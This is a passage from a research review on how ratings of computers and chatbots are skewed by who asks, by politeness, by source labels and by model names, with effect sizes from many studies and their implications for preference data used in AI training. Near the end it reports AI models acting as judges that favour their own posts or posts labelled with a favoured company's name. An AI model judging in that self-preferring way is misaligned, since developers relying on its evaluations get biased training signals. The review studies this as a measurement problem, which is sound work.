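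Both groups averaged 5.7, with a negligible difference in the opposite direction from the one predicted (*d* = −0.03). The spread of opinion did not differ significantly either, at 2.2 on the same computer and 2.1 on the other.

The result is incompatible with an effect as large as the one from Stanford. The 95% interval for Heyselaar's *d*, calculated from the group sizes, is roughly −0.37 to 0.31, which doesn't overlap with the Stanford interval. A small effect is still possible. Heyselaar planned her sample to have an 80% chance of detecting a *d* of 0.5, but an experiment of that size would detect a true effect of 0.2 only about one time in five.

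The table lists her result with the other comparisons that have both an effect size and an interval available. A positive number means the machine received higher ratings when it asked for them itself.

| Rated machine | Other asker | People compared | *d* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop computer, Stanford | Identical computer | 20 | 1.57 | 0.6 to 2.6 |
| Smartphone | Phone of the same model | 72 | 0.15 | −0.31 to 0.62 |
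| Smartphone | Participant's own phone | 72 | 0.57 | 0.10 to 1.04 |
| Robot, likability | Another robot | 72 | 0.41 | −0.07 to 0.88 |
| Robot, likability | Tablet | 71 | −0.06 | −0.54 to 0.41 |
| Robot, conversation quality | Another robot | 72 | 0.07 | −0.40 to 0.54 |
| Robot, conversation quality | Tablet | 71 | −0.38 | −0.86 to 0.10 |
| Desktop computer, Heyselaar | Identical computer | 132 | −0.03 | −0.37 to 0.31 |

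The three later experiments each compared the rated machine with a similar one. The average of those comparisons, weighted by precision, is a *d* of about 0.13 (interval −0.11 to 0.37) using the robot's likability as the outcome of the robot experiment, or about 0.04 (−0.19 to 0.28) using conversation quality. These are rough estimates because they combine different machines and questions, but they suggest that the effect could be zero and is unlikely to be much above a third of a standard deviation.

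An effect of 0.13 standard deviations would be too small to notice in a single conversation. If individual star ratings have a standard deviation of one star, it adds about an eighth of a star to the average. That could still put a chatbot ahead of one whose true average is a tenth of a star higher, if only the first chatbot asks for its own ratings.

### Lost novelty or shared data

Heyselaar accepts the original finding and concludes that people have changed. In the early 1990s, few people had the internet at home, and even Stanford students mostly used computers for writing. A computer that taught, tested and commented on their answers was new to them. She argues that people respond socially to a technology while it is new and stop once they are used to it. She points to children who learned more from a robot tutor than from ordinary teaching, though the advantage shrank after three weeks,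 and to people who talked with a chatbot over three weeks and found it less likable each time.

These examples show only that enthusiasm fades. Any excitement about the new tutor should have raised the Stanford students' ratings in both rooms, since everyone had used the same tutor. Novelty could explain the difference between the rooms only if it made people more polite to a machine that asks about its own performance, and neither example addresses that.

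Other experiments don't fit the novelty explanation well. None of Goldstein and colleagues' participants had used a handheld organiser before, but they were harsher when it was present. Only five of the 107 students who met Pepper had taken part in a robot experiment before, but the students were not significantly kinder when Pepper asked. Half of Schneider's participants had never used a voice assistant, but they rated the speaker much as experienced users did. Schneider did not report whether experience changed the gap between the speaker and the desktop computer, which would have been the most direct test.

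Heyselaar's second explanation is that people now assume computers share data. Participants in 2022 may have thought that whatever they typed in the neighbouring room would reach the first computer, and so been polite in both places. The two groups' ratings would then not differ, even though both were too generous.

The averages fit this explanation a little better than the idea that politeness has disappeared. The rating on the same computer barely changed, from 5.6 to 5.7, while the rating from the other room rose from 4.5 to 5.7. If people had stopped being polite, the rating on the same computer should have dropped towards 4.5. But comparing averages across thirty years, two countries and two groups of students is risky. The Dutch students may have liked the lesson more, and the scales may not match, since Heyselaar used nine points and Nass later described the original as using ten.

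Nass had himself reported that people can extend a social tie from one computer to another. In the United States, people were more willing to do a favour for a computer that had helped them than for a different one. In Japan, people also returned the favour to a second computer if it was the same brand as the first. He attributed the difference to Japan's more collectivist culture. His report concerns favours, not ratings, but it suggests that an identical computer in another room isn't always a neutral third party, because some people may see it as representing the same company.

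That raises a problem for several of the failed repetitions. Heyselaar's two computers were identical, the second test phone was the same model as the first, and NAO and Pepper come from the same manufacturer. If participants were polite to the brand or the network, those comparisons would not reveal it. The objection applies less to the tablet in the robot experiment. If politeness had inflated the ratings that NAO collected, the tablet should have collected lower ones, but it collected higher ones.

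An experimenter could easily test the shared-data explanation by telling one group that the second computer is offline and that only a researcher will see the answers. A paper questionnaire would also help, because participants would not expect it to send their answers to the first computer. Heyselaar's data cannot distinguish between the two explanations, and she calls for follow-up studies that measure what participants believe. A third possibility is that the effect was always small and the Stanford experiments overestimated it. The failures to find the effect with unfamiliar organisers and robots favour this explanation over lost novelty, but it would mean that two striking results from the same laboratory were partly luck.

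### Older participants

Most of these experiments used students, and Heyselaar's participants were 22.7 years old on average. *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, a later preprint, compares age groups. In line with her result, it reports no effect among people aged 18 to 29, but it finds that older adults, particularly those aged 43 to 51, still respond socially to computers. It proposes that younger people's greater familiarity with computers has desensitised them to the machines' social cues.

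A student who was 20 when Nass's first experiment appeared in 1994 turned 49 in 2023. The people who still show the effect may therefore belong to roughly the generation in which he found it, which would support Heyselaar's view that the original effect was real and has faded in younger people. The familiarity explanation fits less well, because people in their forties have often worked with computers for decades. If unfamiliarity causes politeness, the effect should be strongest among the oldest participants, not the middle-aged. Dividing a sample by age also makes it more likely that one group will stand out by chance, so another experiment should test that age band by itself before anyone relies on the result.

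If the age difference is real, it would affect which people distort the ratings as well as how much they distort them. A chatbot popular with people in their late forties could get higher ratings than one that students prefer, even if both groups were equally satisfied.

### How far the results carry over to chatbots

The machines rated in these experiments followed scripts. Schneider's smart speaker accepted any answer, even one unrelated to its question, and the Stanford computer taught everyone the same 20 facts. None was a chatbot built on a large language model, which responds to what the user writes and may have spent an hour helping with a job application before asking for a rating.

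People may be more polite towards such a chatbot because it calls itself "I" and can express concern, two kinds of language that the Stanford researchers deliberately excluded. But the robot experiment is a reason not to assume that more humanlike behaviour produces higher ratings. Chatbot users also have their own problems to solve, and like the people who struggled with handheld organisers, they may care more about whether the chatbot worked.

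Participants in the experiments also gave only absolute ratings of a tutor, a phone or a conversation, and never chose between two answers. Being equally polite about both answers does not change which one a rater prefers, so even the full Stanford effect would not necessarily alter preference labels.

A direct test would randomly assign users who have just finished a conversation with a chatbot to be asked for a rating by the chatbot itself, by a different company's chatbot, or by a plain form stating that only researchers will read the answers. Detecting a *d* of 0.2 with 80% probability would take about 394 people per group, and a *d* of 0.1 would take about 1,571. These samples are large for a university laboratory but small for a company that already asks its users for ratings.

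## Survey experiments on who or what asks the questions

Survey researchers compared computers with human interviewers decades before anyone rated a chatbot, often to get honest answers about drugs, crime and mental illness. They kept the questions the same and changed who or what asked them. Their combined samples include well over 100,000 people, far more than the politeness experiments had. But most of their questions were about the person answering, whereas people who rate an AI system answer questions about the system. Someone who accurately reports their drinking to a computer might still rate it too generously when it asks whether it was easy to talk to.

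### Telling a computer about oneself

Weisband and Kiesler (1996), in *Self Disclosure on Computer Forms*, pooled 39 experiments from 1969 to 1994. Each measured how much people disclosed on a computer form compared with a face-to-face interview, a paper form or both. The topics ranged from criminal records to consumer complaints. Researchers usually treat more disclosure as more honesty because they assume that few people invent embarrassing facts about themselves.

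People disclosed more to a computer, by an average of 0.33 standard deviations (95% interval 0.28 to 0.39). Results varied across the experiments much more than chance would explain, and excluding six outliers reduced the average to 0.21.

The computer's advantage was 0.62 over a face-to-face interviewer but only 0.20 over paper, so most of the advantage seems to come from removing the interviewer, which paper also does. The advantage was larger for sensitive questions (0.35) than for others (0.16). Weisband and Kiesler treated questions about satisfaction with a job or product as less sensitive, and those are the closest to a rating of an AI system.

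The effect shrank over the years, from 0.63 in studies published up to 1982 to 0.44 in those from 1987 to 1991, and it was significantly lower again after that. The data offer little support for familiarity with computers as the explanation, though it is the obvious one, as it was for the failed politeness experiments. Students presumably knew computers better than other adults, but the effect was no smaller among them (0.29 against 0.16, a difference that could be due to chance). Weisband and Kiesler also mention a study in which computer scientists disclosed even more on a computer than other people did.

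They suggest that the software may have changed more than the people did. Early programs often didn't let respondents change earlier answers, so some of the extra disclosure may have been accidental. Later programs looked more like paper forms, which may have reminded people that somebody would read their answers.

Later research found almost no difference between computer and paper on one common measure, the social desirability scale. This scale lists claims that sound admirable but are rarely true, such as "I never regret my decisions". A person who agrees with many of them is probably trying to look good. *Social desirability is the same in offline, online, and paper surveys* (2014) combined 51 studies with 16,700 participants and found an average difference between computer and paper of 0.00 or −0.01, depending on the statistical method. The later studies also tended to be larger, so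 some of the big early effects may have been sampling error. Gnambs and Kaspar (2017), in *Socially Desirable Responding in Web-Based Questionnaires*, added personality and mental health questionnaires and found a difference of 0.01.

An early experiment, *Social desirability, anonymity, and Internet-based questionnaires*, had suggested the opposite. Participants described themselves least favorably when they answered anonymously on the web and most favorably when they put their names on paper forms. Anonymity had a separate effect, which suggests that people care more about who can identify them than about whether they answer on the web or on paper.

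People may still admit to particular acts more readily on a computer. Gnambs and Kaspar (2014), in *Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes*, collected 460 effect sizes from surveys of 125,672 people and found that respondents reported significantly more undesirable behaviour on computer forms than on paper. With a sample that large, even a tiny difference would be statistically significant.

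These later meta-analyses compared computers only with paper, so they don't overturn Weisband and Kiesler's larger figure for computers versus human interviewers. That second comparison is the relevant one if an AI interviewer replaces a human.

People can still work out what the investigator hopes for when they fill in a form on a computer. *When students give biased responses to researchers* compared online with paper surveys and found that students were more sensitive to signs of the researcher's wishes online, and interpreted them more. A rater working alone at a screen, with nobody to impress, may still notice which answer the company would like.

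### Adding a face to the form

If people apply social rules to computers, as the CASA theory holds, a form that shows a face and uses friendly language should make them guard their image again. In *Social Presence in Web Surveys*, Tourangeau, Couper and Steiger tested this outside the laboratory. They emailed 15,000 web users, and 3,047 completed a questionnaire on topics including drinking, drugs, voting and gender roles. At several points, a third of respondents saw a photograph of a male researcher, a third saw one of a female researcher, and the rest saw only the study's logo. Half of each group also got a chattier version that addressed them by name and repeated some of their earlier answers.

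The photographs had almost no effect on what people said about themselves. Out of seven possible embarrassing answers, such as having used cocaine or skipped the last election, respondents gave an average of 3.27 with the logo, 3.21 with the man and 3.31 with the woman. Scores on two social desirability scales didn't differ significantly either, and the chattier wording made no difference. With about 1,000 people per picture, the experiment had about a 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.15 standard deviations.

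Attitudes to men and women did shift in the predicted direction. On a scale from 8 to 24, with higher scores meaning more feminist views, respondents averaged 17.77 with the male researcher, 18.09 with the logo and 18.19 with the female researcher. The gap between the male and female researcher conditions is about 0.12 standard deviations. These questions came closest to being about the researcher, since the woman in the photograph belonged to the group respondents were judging.

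The shift may reflect politeness to the pictured researcher, or, more simply, a woman's face may bring women to mind and influence the next answer. Tourangeau and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. The shift may also be due to chance. They report 18 comparisons, and chance alone would make about one of them significant. In the other significant result, people who saw the woman were the least likely to say they had voted, which was contrary to the researchers' prediction.

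Based on the laboratory literature, they had expected larger effects, and they could only guess why they didn't find them. Being a student or having answered web surveys before made no difference. They suggest instead that laboratory volunteers know they are in an experiment and look for clues to its purpose, while people who fill in a web survey at home take it to be a survey. A person who clicks a thumbs button has even less reason to suspect an experiment.

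Kang and Morie (2013) used an animated character instead of a photograph. They cite Krämer and colleagues, who found that people choosing a television programme were more inclined to pick the educational documentary over entertainment when an animated character asked them. Kang and Morie asked 294 online workers questions about lying and other lapses, presented either by the character or as plain text. In some versions the interviewer confessed first, with lines such as "I tell lies too if I have to."

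The preliminary analysis showed no overall difference between the character and the text, or between the interviewers that confessed and those that didn't. Self-conscious people gave franker answers than others to the character that confessed, but this was one of four subgroup comparisons. It also doesn't show that the confession made them franker, because both groups heard the same confession.

### When people think nobody is listening

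Some researchers showed everyone the same interviewer but varied what they told people about it. In *It's Only a Computer*, Gratch, Lucas and colleagues had an animated woman on a screen conduct a spoken health interview, with questions such as how easily the participant slept. They told some participants that she ran on artificial intelligence, and others that she was like a puppet and that a colleague in the next room would watch, listen and choose her lines. A hidden person controlled her in some sessions and software did in the others, regardless of what the participant had been told.

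Participants who believed that no person was listening felt less afraid of being judged, by about 0.38 standard deviations. (Gratch and colleagues give 0.75, which doesn't match their own averages and standard errors.) These participants also scored lower on a scale of impression management, by 0.37. Whether a person was really in control had no detectable effect on either measure.

About 145 of the 239 recruits remained in most of these analyses. The researchers excluded everyone who didn't believe what they were told about the interviewer, along with sessions in which the system failed or the hidden operator had learned what the participant believed. Excluding the sceptics weakens the random assignment, because people who doubt that a machine is automatic may differ from those who doubt that a person is controlling it.

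The outcomes were also self-reports of how people had felt, which don't show whether they told the truth. Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?* describes a study of this kind with better measures. Participants who thought they were talking only to a computer showed more intense sadness on their faces, and an outside observer's judgments of their answers indicated that they were more open.

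Gratch and colleagues cite work by Vardoulakis in which patients, over time, gave more socially desirable answers to a virtual human and fewer to a text-based system. If that holds more widely, a chatbot with a face and a voice could lose some of its advantage as an interviewer over months of use.

### Frank about themselves, kinder to the machine

Gratch and colleagues also asked people to rate the interviewing system's usability. Those who believed it was automatic rated it slightly higher (72.5 against 68.5, *d* = 0.30, p = 0.075). The belief that made people less guarded may therefore also have led them to rate the system more generously.

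Real automation lowered the system's ratings. Seeming automatic may have raised them, but the evidence for that is weaker. The software made more mistakes than the human operators, and people who had talked to the automatic version rated it 67.2, compared with 73.9 for the version run by a person.

This looks like a label effect. It was not a politeness effect, because participants gave the ratings in a questionnaire after the interview had ended. Gratch and colleagues suggest that people may have extended their feeling of safety to the system or been impressed that a machine could hold a conversation by itself, neither of which is a judgment of how well the system worked.

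Another experiment measured how people behaved towards an interviewer separately from what they thought of it. Aharoni and Fridlund (2007), in *Social reactions toward people vs. computers*, gave 40 students a mock job interview over an audio link. Every student heard the same recording of ten questions in a man's voice, which the researchers had distorted so that it could pass for human or machine. They told half the students that the interviewer was a person and the other half that it was an artificially intelligent program.

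Students were more courteous to the "human" interviewer, smiling more and making more effort to fill silences. Yet they rated the two interviewers about the same for competence, likeability and other traits, at least on a form that the experimenter handed them afterwards.

With only 20 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference in ratings. Students also tended to doubt that a person was speaking, and believed the computer story much more readily. They still smiled more at the supposed person, so even a label they tended to doubt changed their behaviour.

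The interviewer's verdict did change the ratings. At the end, the interviewer told each student whether they had got the pretend job, and the experimenters had fixed the answer in advance. Students who were told they had got it rated the interviewer as more likeable, sociable and expert, even though they knew the job didn't exist. This happened whether they thought the interviewer was a person or a program. A chatbot that tells a user her business plan is excellent may get a better rating in the same way, and because it gives different users different verdicts, that bias won't cancel out within a product.

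These experiments don't justify assuming that a machine that gets candid answers on one subject will get them on every subject. In an interview like those Anthropic runs, where an AI system asks people about AI, a participant may speak freely about using a chatbot to write a eulogy and then overstate how well the chatbot did. The embarrassing admission would make the whole interview look honest, but it is little evidence that the praise was honest.

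### When the asker made one of the things being judged

People may change an answer to avoid embarrassment, or because the asker has a stake in it. Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012), in *Yours is Better!*, cite research from Indonesian health centres, where government workers had trouble collecting useful data on patient satisfaction because patients held back their criticism. They ran 450 short interviews in Bangalore, India, to measure how much such a stake can affect people's choices.

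In the first experiment, the interviewer showed each of 200 men the same 21-second music video on two identical smartphones, one after the other. She said she was a computer scientist trying to improve video players and that one of the phones "uses my new player". She then asked for his honest opinion on which video looked better, or whether they looked the same. The order varied at random.

Half the men were students at an elite scientific institute and half drove auto rickshaws, the three-wheeled taxis common in Indian cities. Each man met one of two interviewers, both graduate students. One had grown up in the neighbourhood, and the other was a white foreigner who needed the local interviewer to translate when she spoke to the drivers.

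| Participants | Interviewer | Preferred hers | Preferred the other | Said they looked the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickshaw drivers | Foreign, with translator | 35 | 7 | 8 |
| Rickshaw drivers | Local | 19 | 9 | 22 |
| Students | Foreign | 25 | 11 | 14 |
| Students | Local | 24 | 14 | 12 |

Altogether, 103 men preferred the interviewer's video and 41 preferred the other, a ratio of 2.5 to 1 between identical clips. With the foreign interviewer and the drivers, the ratio was 5 to 1. In the Bradley-Terry model, a ratio of 2.5 to 1 corresponds to a bias *b* of about 0.92, more than twice the 0.4 in the worked example, and would add about 160 Elo points on a leaderboard. That calculation leaves out the 56 men who saw no difference. If each of them counts as half a vote for each video, the interviewer's video gets about 65% of the votes.

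In the second experiment, Dell and colleagues made one clip obviously worse by cutting its resolution from 640 by 480 pixels to 120 by 90 and halving its frame rate. When the interviewer claimed neither clip, 47 of 50 students and 38 of 50 drivers preferred the sharper one, while one student and four drivers preferred the worse one.

When the interviewer said the bad clip was hers, 10 of 50 students chose it. Among the drivers, 18 of 50 chose it with the local interviewer and 27 of 50 with the foreign one. Only 19 drivers told the foreign interviewer that the sharp clip was better, so she would have concluded from her own data that the bad clip was at least as good. The lead of 27 to 19 is not statistically significant, but the change from when the clip was unclaimed is.

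The difference in quality between the clips limited the effect of the interviewer's claim less than a fixed bias would predict. A fixed bias would add the same amount to the log odds in both experiments, and so multiply the odds of choosing her clip by the same factor. When the foreign interviewer questioned drivers, the factor was 5 with identical clips and about 13 when her clip was degraded. The second figure depends on the four drivers who preferred the degraded clip when nobody claimed it, so the increase may be due to chance. Still, it is a reason for caution about assuming that bias affects choices only when the clips are similar in quality.

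### Courtesy, belief or novelty

The men may have been polite, or they may really have seen a better picture. When Dell and colleagues asked them to explain their choices, many gave detailed technical reasons for preferring one of two identical clips. One student said the frame rate of the interviewer's player reduced the blur he saw on the other player. Another saw smoother edges where colours contrasted, and a driver asked whether the interviewer's player would come on the market.

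Dell and colleagues conclude that many participants genuinely believed the interviewer's video was better. The participants' comments fit that conclusion, but someone who chose the video out of courtesy would also have to come up with a reason when asked why. One man hoped the interviewer wouldn't be cross if his honest opinion was wrong, so at least one participant was thinking about pleasing her. In either case, a rater's persuasive explanation is not evidence that the rating is sound, so developers who ask raters to justify their preferences should not treat the justifications as a check.

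The script also mixed two cues, because the interviewer said that the player was both hers and new. When she claimed neither clip, she gave neither cue. People tend to expect a new version to improve on an old one, so some of the men may have chosen the player because it was new, regardless of whose work it was. If she had called one player "my old one" and the other "a colleague's new one", the two explanations would have predicted different choices.

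The evidence for a difference between the interviewers is weaker than the evidence for the overall bias. The gap between the foreign and the local interviewer was not significant with identical clips (p = 0.13) and barely significant with the degraded one (p = 0.049). The foreign interviewer also brought a second person whenever she talked to drivers, so her status, her foreignness and the extra listener could each have contributed to the gap. Dell and colleagues note that the direction of the effect may depend on the place, since research in rural Kenya suggests that people there may treat outsiders with suspicion. All the participants were men and both interviewers were women, so the effect of gender is unknown.

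Unlike the participants in the politeness experiments, these men chose between two things, and the interviewer's claim to one of them swayed their choice. That difference matters for AI training. An employee who shows testers "our new model" beside the current one makes almost the same claim as the interviewer in Bangalore. A chatbot that asks users to compare its answer with a rival's does something similar, but the Bangalore interviewer was human, and the bias might be much smaller when a machine asks.

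## Experiments that change what raters are told about the source

The interviewer in Bangalore gave people two reasons to prefer her video player: it was hers and it was new. People who try a new chatbot have often heard something like the second reason from a launch announcement, a leaderboard or a colleague. To test how such information affects ratings, researchers give people the same chatbot or text and change only the description of its source. The asker stays the same, so politeness to the asker can't explain a difference in the ratings.

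### One chatbot, three descriptions

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) recruited 162 people in the United States. Each used one of six models, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family. Before starting, they read a web page that gave a model's name and release year, scored its reasoning, speed and creativity from one to four, and compared it with the others in its family. A third of the participants read about the model they were about to use, a third read about a better one (for example, GPT-5 when they would be using GPT-3.5), and a third read about a worse one.

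Everyone then used the chatbot to try to recreate a picture, write to an office furniture dealer to apply for a sales job, and turn strings of letters into funny acronyms. The best entry in each task earned a $10 bonus. Before and after the tasks, participants rated the chatbot's intelligence on a seven-point scale and its usefulness and ease of use on a five-point scale.

Before the tasks, people rated the model's intelligence 5.46 on average when their page overstated its ability, 5.33 when the page was accurate and 4.79 when it understated the model's ability. The overstated and understated groups differed by a *d* of 0.66. For usefulness and ease of use, the averages were 4.21, 4.05 and 3.96 in the same order, and the first and last groups differed by a *d* of 0.43.

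People knew nothing about the chatbot except what the page said, so these first ratings show little more than that they believed it. The page's effect was probably larger than the difference between the group averages, because each group read a mixture of descriptions. Two thirds of the overstated group read about the best model in the family, and two thirds of the understated group read about the worst. The remaining third of each group read about the middle model. If the first ratings depended only on the page, people who read about the best model rated the chatbot's intelligence about one point higher than people who read about the worst.

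By the same reasoning, the accurate group should fall halfway between the other two, so its position nearer the top is probably due to chance and isn't evidence that a bad description hurts more than a good one helps.

In one sentence of the paper's description of the procedure, the first survey comes before the web page, which would mean the page could not have caused the gap. That sentence is probably a mistake, since the page comes first in the rest of the paper.

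After the tasks, ratings had fallen in the overstated group and risen in the understated group, but Morabito and colleagues report that the gap did not fully close. Their results section gives a statistical test for the gap before use but not for the gap that remained, so the size of the remaining gap is uncertain. The page influenced frequent chatbot users and people who felt comfortable with chatbots about as much as it influenced others.

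The best model in a family can't be described as a better one, so participants whose model was overstated had used weaker models on average, and two thirds of them had used the weakest. If they still gave higher ratings than participants who had mostly used the strongest model, the description affected their ratings more than the real difference in ability did.

The same imbalance weakens another of the paper's findings, that descriptions change how people work. On the acronym task, the overstated group sent more and shorter messages and submitted answers closer to the chatbot's wording. Morabito and colleagues attribute this to the description. But people with a weak model may have had to ask again more often, and the group averages don't separate the two causes.

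### The real model still decided the results

The description did not detectably change the quality of what people produced. Morabito and colleagues had GPT-5 score the pictures, messages and acronyms. Each step up in the real model's rank within its family raised the scores by about 0.44 standard deviations (p = 0.0006). Each step in the description, from understated to accurate to overstated, raised them by 0.14, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.28).

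The quality of a person's work did not predict how much their ratings of the chatbot changed, but whether the chatbot had met their expectations did, with a standardised coefficient of about 0.5. Part of this contrast comes from how the researchers measured the two predictors. Each person reported both whether the chatbot met their expectations and what they thought of it, so the two answers were likely to agree. The quality scores came from an AI judge and correlated only 0.30 with the average of three human raters, about as well as those raters agreed with one another. Random error in the scores would weaken any measured link between quality and opinion.

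The paper goes further and claims that users' ratings, "including the preference data driving public leaderboards", measure expectations at least as much as they measure the model. The experiment doesn't establish this for a leaderboard such as Arena's. Participants read a name and a description before rating, whereas Arena's official rankings use only anonymous votes. Participants also rated one chatbot each and never chose between two answers.

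Supporting the phrase "at least as much" would also require a different analysis. Morabito and colleagues explained how much each person's ratings changed during the session, but a ranking depends on the final ratings. Someone who gives a chatbot 6 before and after the tasks shows no change, and neither does someone who gives it 3 both times. To compare the description's influence with the model's, the researchers would have to estimate both effects on the final ratings.

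The finding applies better to thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and satisfaction surveys inside a product, where users know which model they have. If a company heavily advertises a new model and compares its approval ratings this month with the old model's last month, it could mistake the effect of the advertising for an improvement in the model.

Anonymous votes can also affect what people expect of a model when they see its name. The scores for reasoning and creativity on the web page came from the models' positions on Arena's leaderboards, which people also see in ordinary life. A model that wins anonymous votes may therefore get higher ratings wherever its name is shown. Morabito and colleagues note that hiding the name works only if users can't recognise the model from its answers.

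### The same text, labelled human or AI

A chatbot's replies depend on what its user types, so no two people in that experiment saw exactly the same output. Researchers can hold the content constant by showing all raters the same finished text and changing only its stated source.

Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, paired texts by people with AI versions of the same material. The AI versions were reworded introductions to Wikipedia articles, summaries of news stories, and paragraphs arguing for a position, such as that a ban on petrol cars would come too soon. They came from GPT-4o, Claude 2 and a small Llama model. Mechanical Turk workers chose the better text in each pair, making 16,200 judgments in all. One group saw no labels, another saw correct labels, and a third saw the labels "Human Generated" and "AI Generated" swapped.

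Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, ran a similar experiment with literature. They took 30 passages from *Exercises in Style* (1947), in which the French writer Raymond Queneau tells one story about a bus passenger in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Then 556 people chose which of two passages better fitted a style such as "Cockney" or "Sonnet".

The table shows the share of choices that went to the text a person had really written. The last column gives the advantage of the "human" label in Elo points, calculated from the difference between results with correct and swapped labels, using the bias term *b* in the Bradley-Terry model.

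| Texts | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels | Advantage of the "human" label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded introductions | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% | 120 Elo points |
| News summaries | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% | 140 Elo points |
| Persuasive paragraphs | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% | 120 Elo points |
| Literary passages | 44.7% | 52.2% | 38.5% | 50 Elo points |

Without labels, people slightly preferred the AI's version in all four comparisons. With correct labels, they preferred the human version, clearly in the first three comparisons and by too little to rule out chance in the fourth. When the labels were swapped, they preferred the AI's version by a wide margin. Correct labels increased the preference for the human version by about 15 or 16 percentage points. The preference "of over 30%" in the summary of Zhu and colleagues' paper is the relative increase.

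The effect was less than half as large for the literary passages, and the two experiments differ in several ways that might explain this. Haverals and Martin asked about one quality, how well a passage fitted a named style, which may have kept people's attention on the words. The Mechanical Turk workers earned 42 to 60 cents for a task that took three or four minutes, so they may have used the label to decide quickly between two similar paragraphs. On the other hand, the literary labels named Queneau and GPT-4, which should have made the effect larger because the names carried some prestige as well as distinguishing human from machine.

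In both experiments, participants who were shown labels saw "human" and "AI" side by side. This makes the purpose of the study easy to guess and leaves open whether participants were rewarding the human label or punishing the AI one.

### Which label does the work

Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic*, avoided both problems by giving each of 505 people only one label. Participants read 32 comments on news stories and rated how logical each was, from one to five. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as the argument that people in Nepal should keep their tradition of fearing snakes because that fear had saved many lives. Some participants read that a human had written all the comments, some that an AI had, some that one had written them with help from the other, and some read nothing about the author. People had actually written all the comments with AI assistance.

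The label made no detectable difference to sound comments, which averaged 3.84. For fallacious comments the differences were large:

| What participants read about the author | Average rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.40 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |

People who thought an AI had written a bad argument rated it about the same as people who knew nothing about the author. People who thought a human had written it rated it nearly one point higher. In this experiment, the bias favored supposed human authors rather than penalizing AI.

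Labeling comments as human-written made raters much worse at telling good arguments from bad. Sound comments scored about 1.4 points above fallacious ones without a label, but only about half a point above them with the human label. Participants who thought a person was the main author also finished in about 25 minutes instead of 28. Nahar and colleagues take this as a sign that these participants relied more on quick impressions and thought less about each comment.

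The ratings showed no sign of contrast, in which disappointed expectations lower a poor answer's rating further. This may be because people have to notice a flaw before it can disappoint them, and a gap in an argument is easy to miss. Ratings of the overpraised chatbots may have fallen during use because people can easily see when a chatbot fails to draw the right picture.

Sun, Dillion and colleagues (2026), in *From Expectation to Evaluation*, raised or lowered expectations more directly, with statements that people read before judging suggestions. Across two experiments (total sample 1,260), higher expectations led to better ratings for suggestions of equal quality. The distortion was greater when expectations and performance were further apart. That fits the fallacy experiment, where the label changed the ratings of the poor comments but not those of the good ones.

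### Whether raters still see the quality

Raters usually responded to the content as well as the label. In the news experiment, summaries labeled "Human Generated" won 76.5% of the time when an AI had written them and 60.8% when a person had. Since the label was the same, the difference must have come from the summaries themselves. The AI summaries were also longer, averaging 44 words compared with 36, which raters may have liked.

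Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) found a similar split with health information. People trusted AI-written text more than human-written text, yet they trusted text labelled as human more than text labelled as AI. If the two effects add together, people would most trust AI-written advice labelled as human. A hospital that honestly labels an AI-written leaflet could then lead patients to trust it less than its content deserves.

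Some of the same researchers tracked people's eye movements as they read in *Label Effects* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026). They again found that people trusted the same content more under a human label, and concluded from the eye-tracking that people rely heavily on the label when they judge. But a long look at a label could mean that people trusted it, doubted it or found it surprising, so the difference in trust is stronger evidence that the label mattered.

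In all these experiments, the human label improved evaluations and the AI label did not, but the tasks were mostly reading and writing. Nahar and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied on AI, or even preferred it, when making decisions, especially if they thought it was more capable than a person. A rater checking a tax calculation might therefore favour the answer marked "AI".

For AI training, telling raters that a human wrote a text matters mainly when human-written text is among the things being compared. In the early summarisation work, for example, some of the summaries that raters compared were reference texts from the dataset. If raters had known which ones these were, they might have favoured them, and the reward model would have learned to score whatever was distinctive about that writing more highly. When raters know that AI wrote both answers, any bias from knowing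 this should largely cancel out.

Beliefs about authorship can affect ratings even without labels. In the unlabelled part of their experiment, Zhu and colleagues first asked workers to guess which text a person had written. For two of the three kinds of text, the guesses were no better than chance, but the guesses were statistically related to which text the workers then preferred. Asking them to guess may have created this link by making them think about authorship first. A rater who guesses without being asked could show the same bias, and the developer could not attribute it to a label.

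### One model's name in place of another's

A leaderboard voter who could see the names would be choosing between two AI models, not between a person and a machine. The cleanest test would show one group two answers labeled with two models' names, and another group the same answers with the names swapped. Zhu, Nahar and their colleagues didn't vary the names of competing models. Morabito and colleagues did, but only within one company's family of models, and their participants never compared answers. Their results suggest that the name of a newer or higher-ranked model raises its ratings, but the study didn't measure how many votes "GPT-5" would win from "Claude 4" if the answers stayed the same.

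*Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025) exchanged the names in this way, but used AI models as the judges. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a blog post of about 200 words for each of ten titles. The models then chose the best post for each title and scored every post for coherence, informativeness and conciseness. They judged the posts without names, with the true names, and with two sets of false names.

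All three judges tended to view a post more favorably when it was labeled "Claude" and less favorably when it was labeled "Gemini". Claude chose its own posts as best 60% of the time when they carried its own name and 18% of the time when they carried Gemini's. Gemini chose its own posts 11% of the time under its own name and 51% under Claude's.

With one set of false names, Gemini favoured posts labelled as Claude's, and Claude gave 54% of its votes to posts labelled as ChatGPT's. Each judge had written those posts itself. These examples contradict the paper's claim that, with these names, the judges consistently favoured posts they believed to be their own. The judges may have liked their own writing whatever name was on it, and they may also have shared an opinion about which company's models are good. With thirty short posts, it's hard to say how much each factor contributed, and the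 reputations of these three names may not carry over to newer models.

### AI judges and their own work

When AI models judge answers, their biases can enter the training data directly. *Justice or Prejudice* (2024) catalogues such biases, including sensitivity to whether model names are visible. It also lists self-preference, in which a judge favours its own answers.

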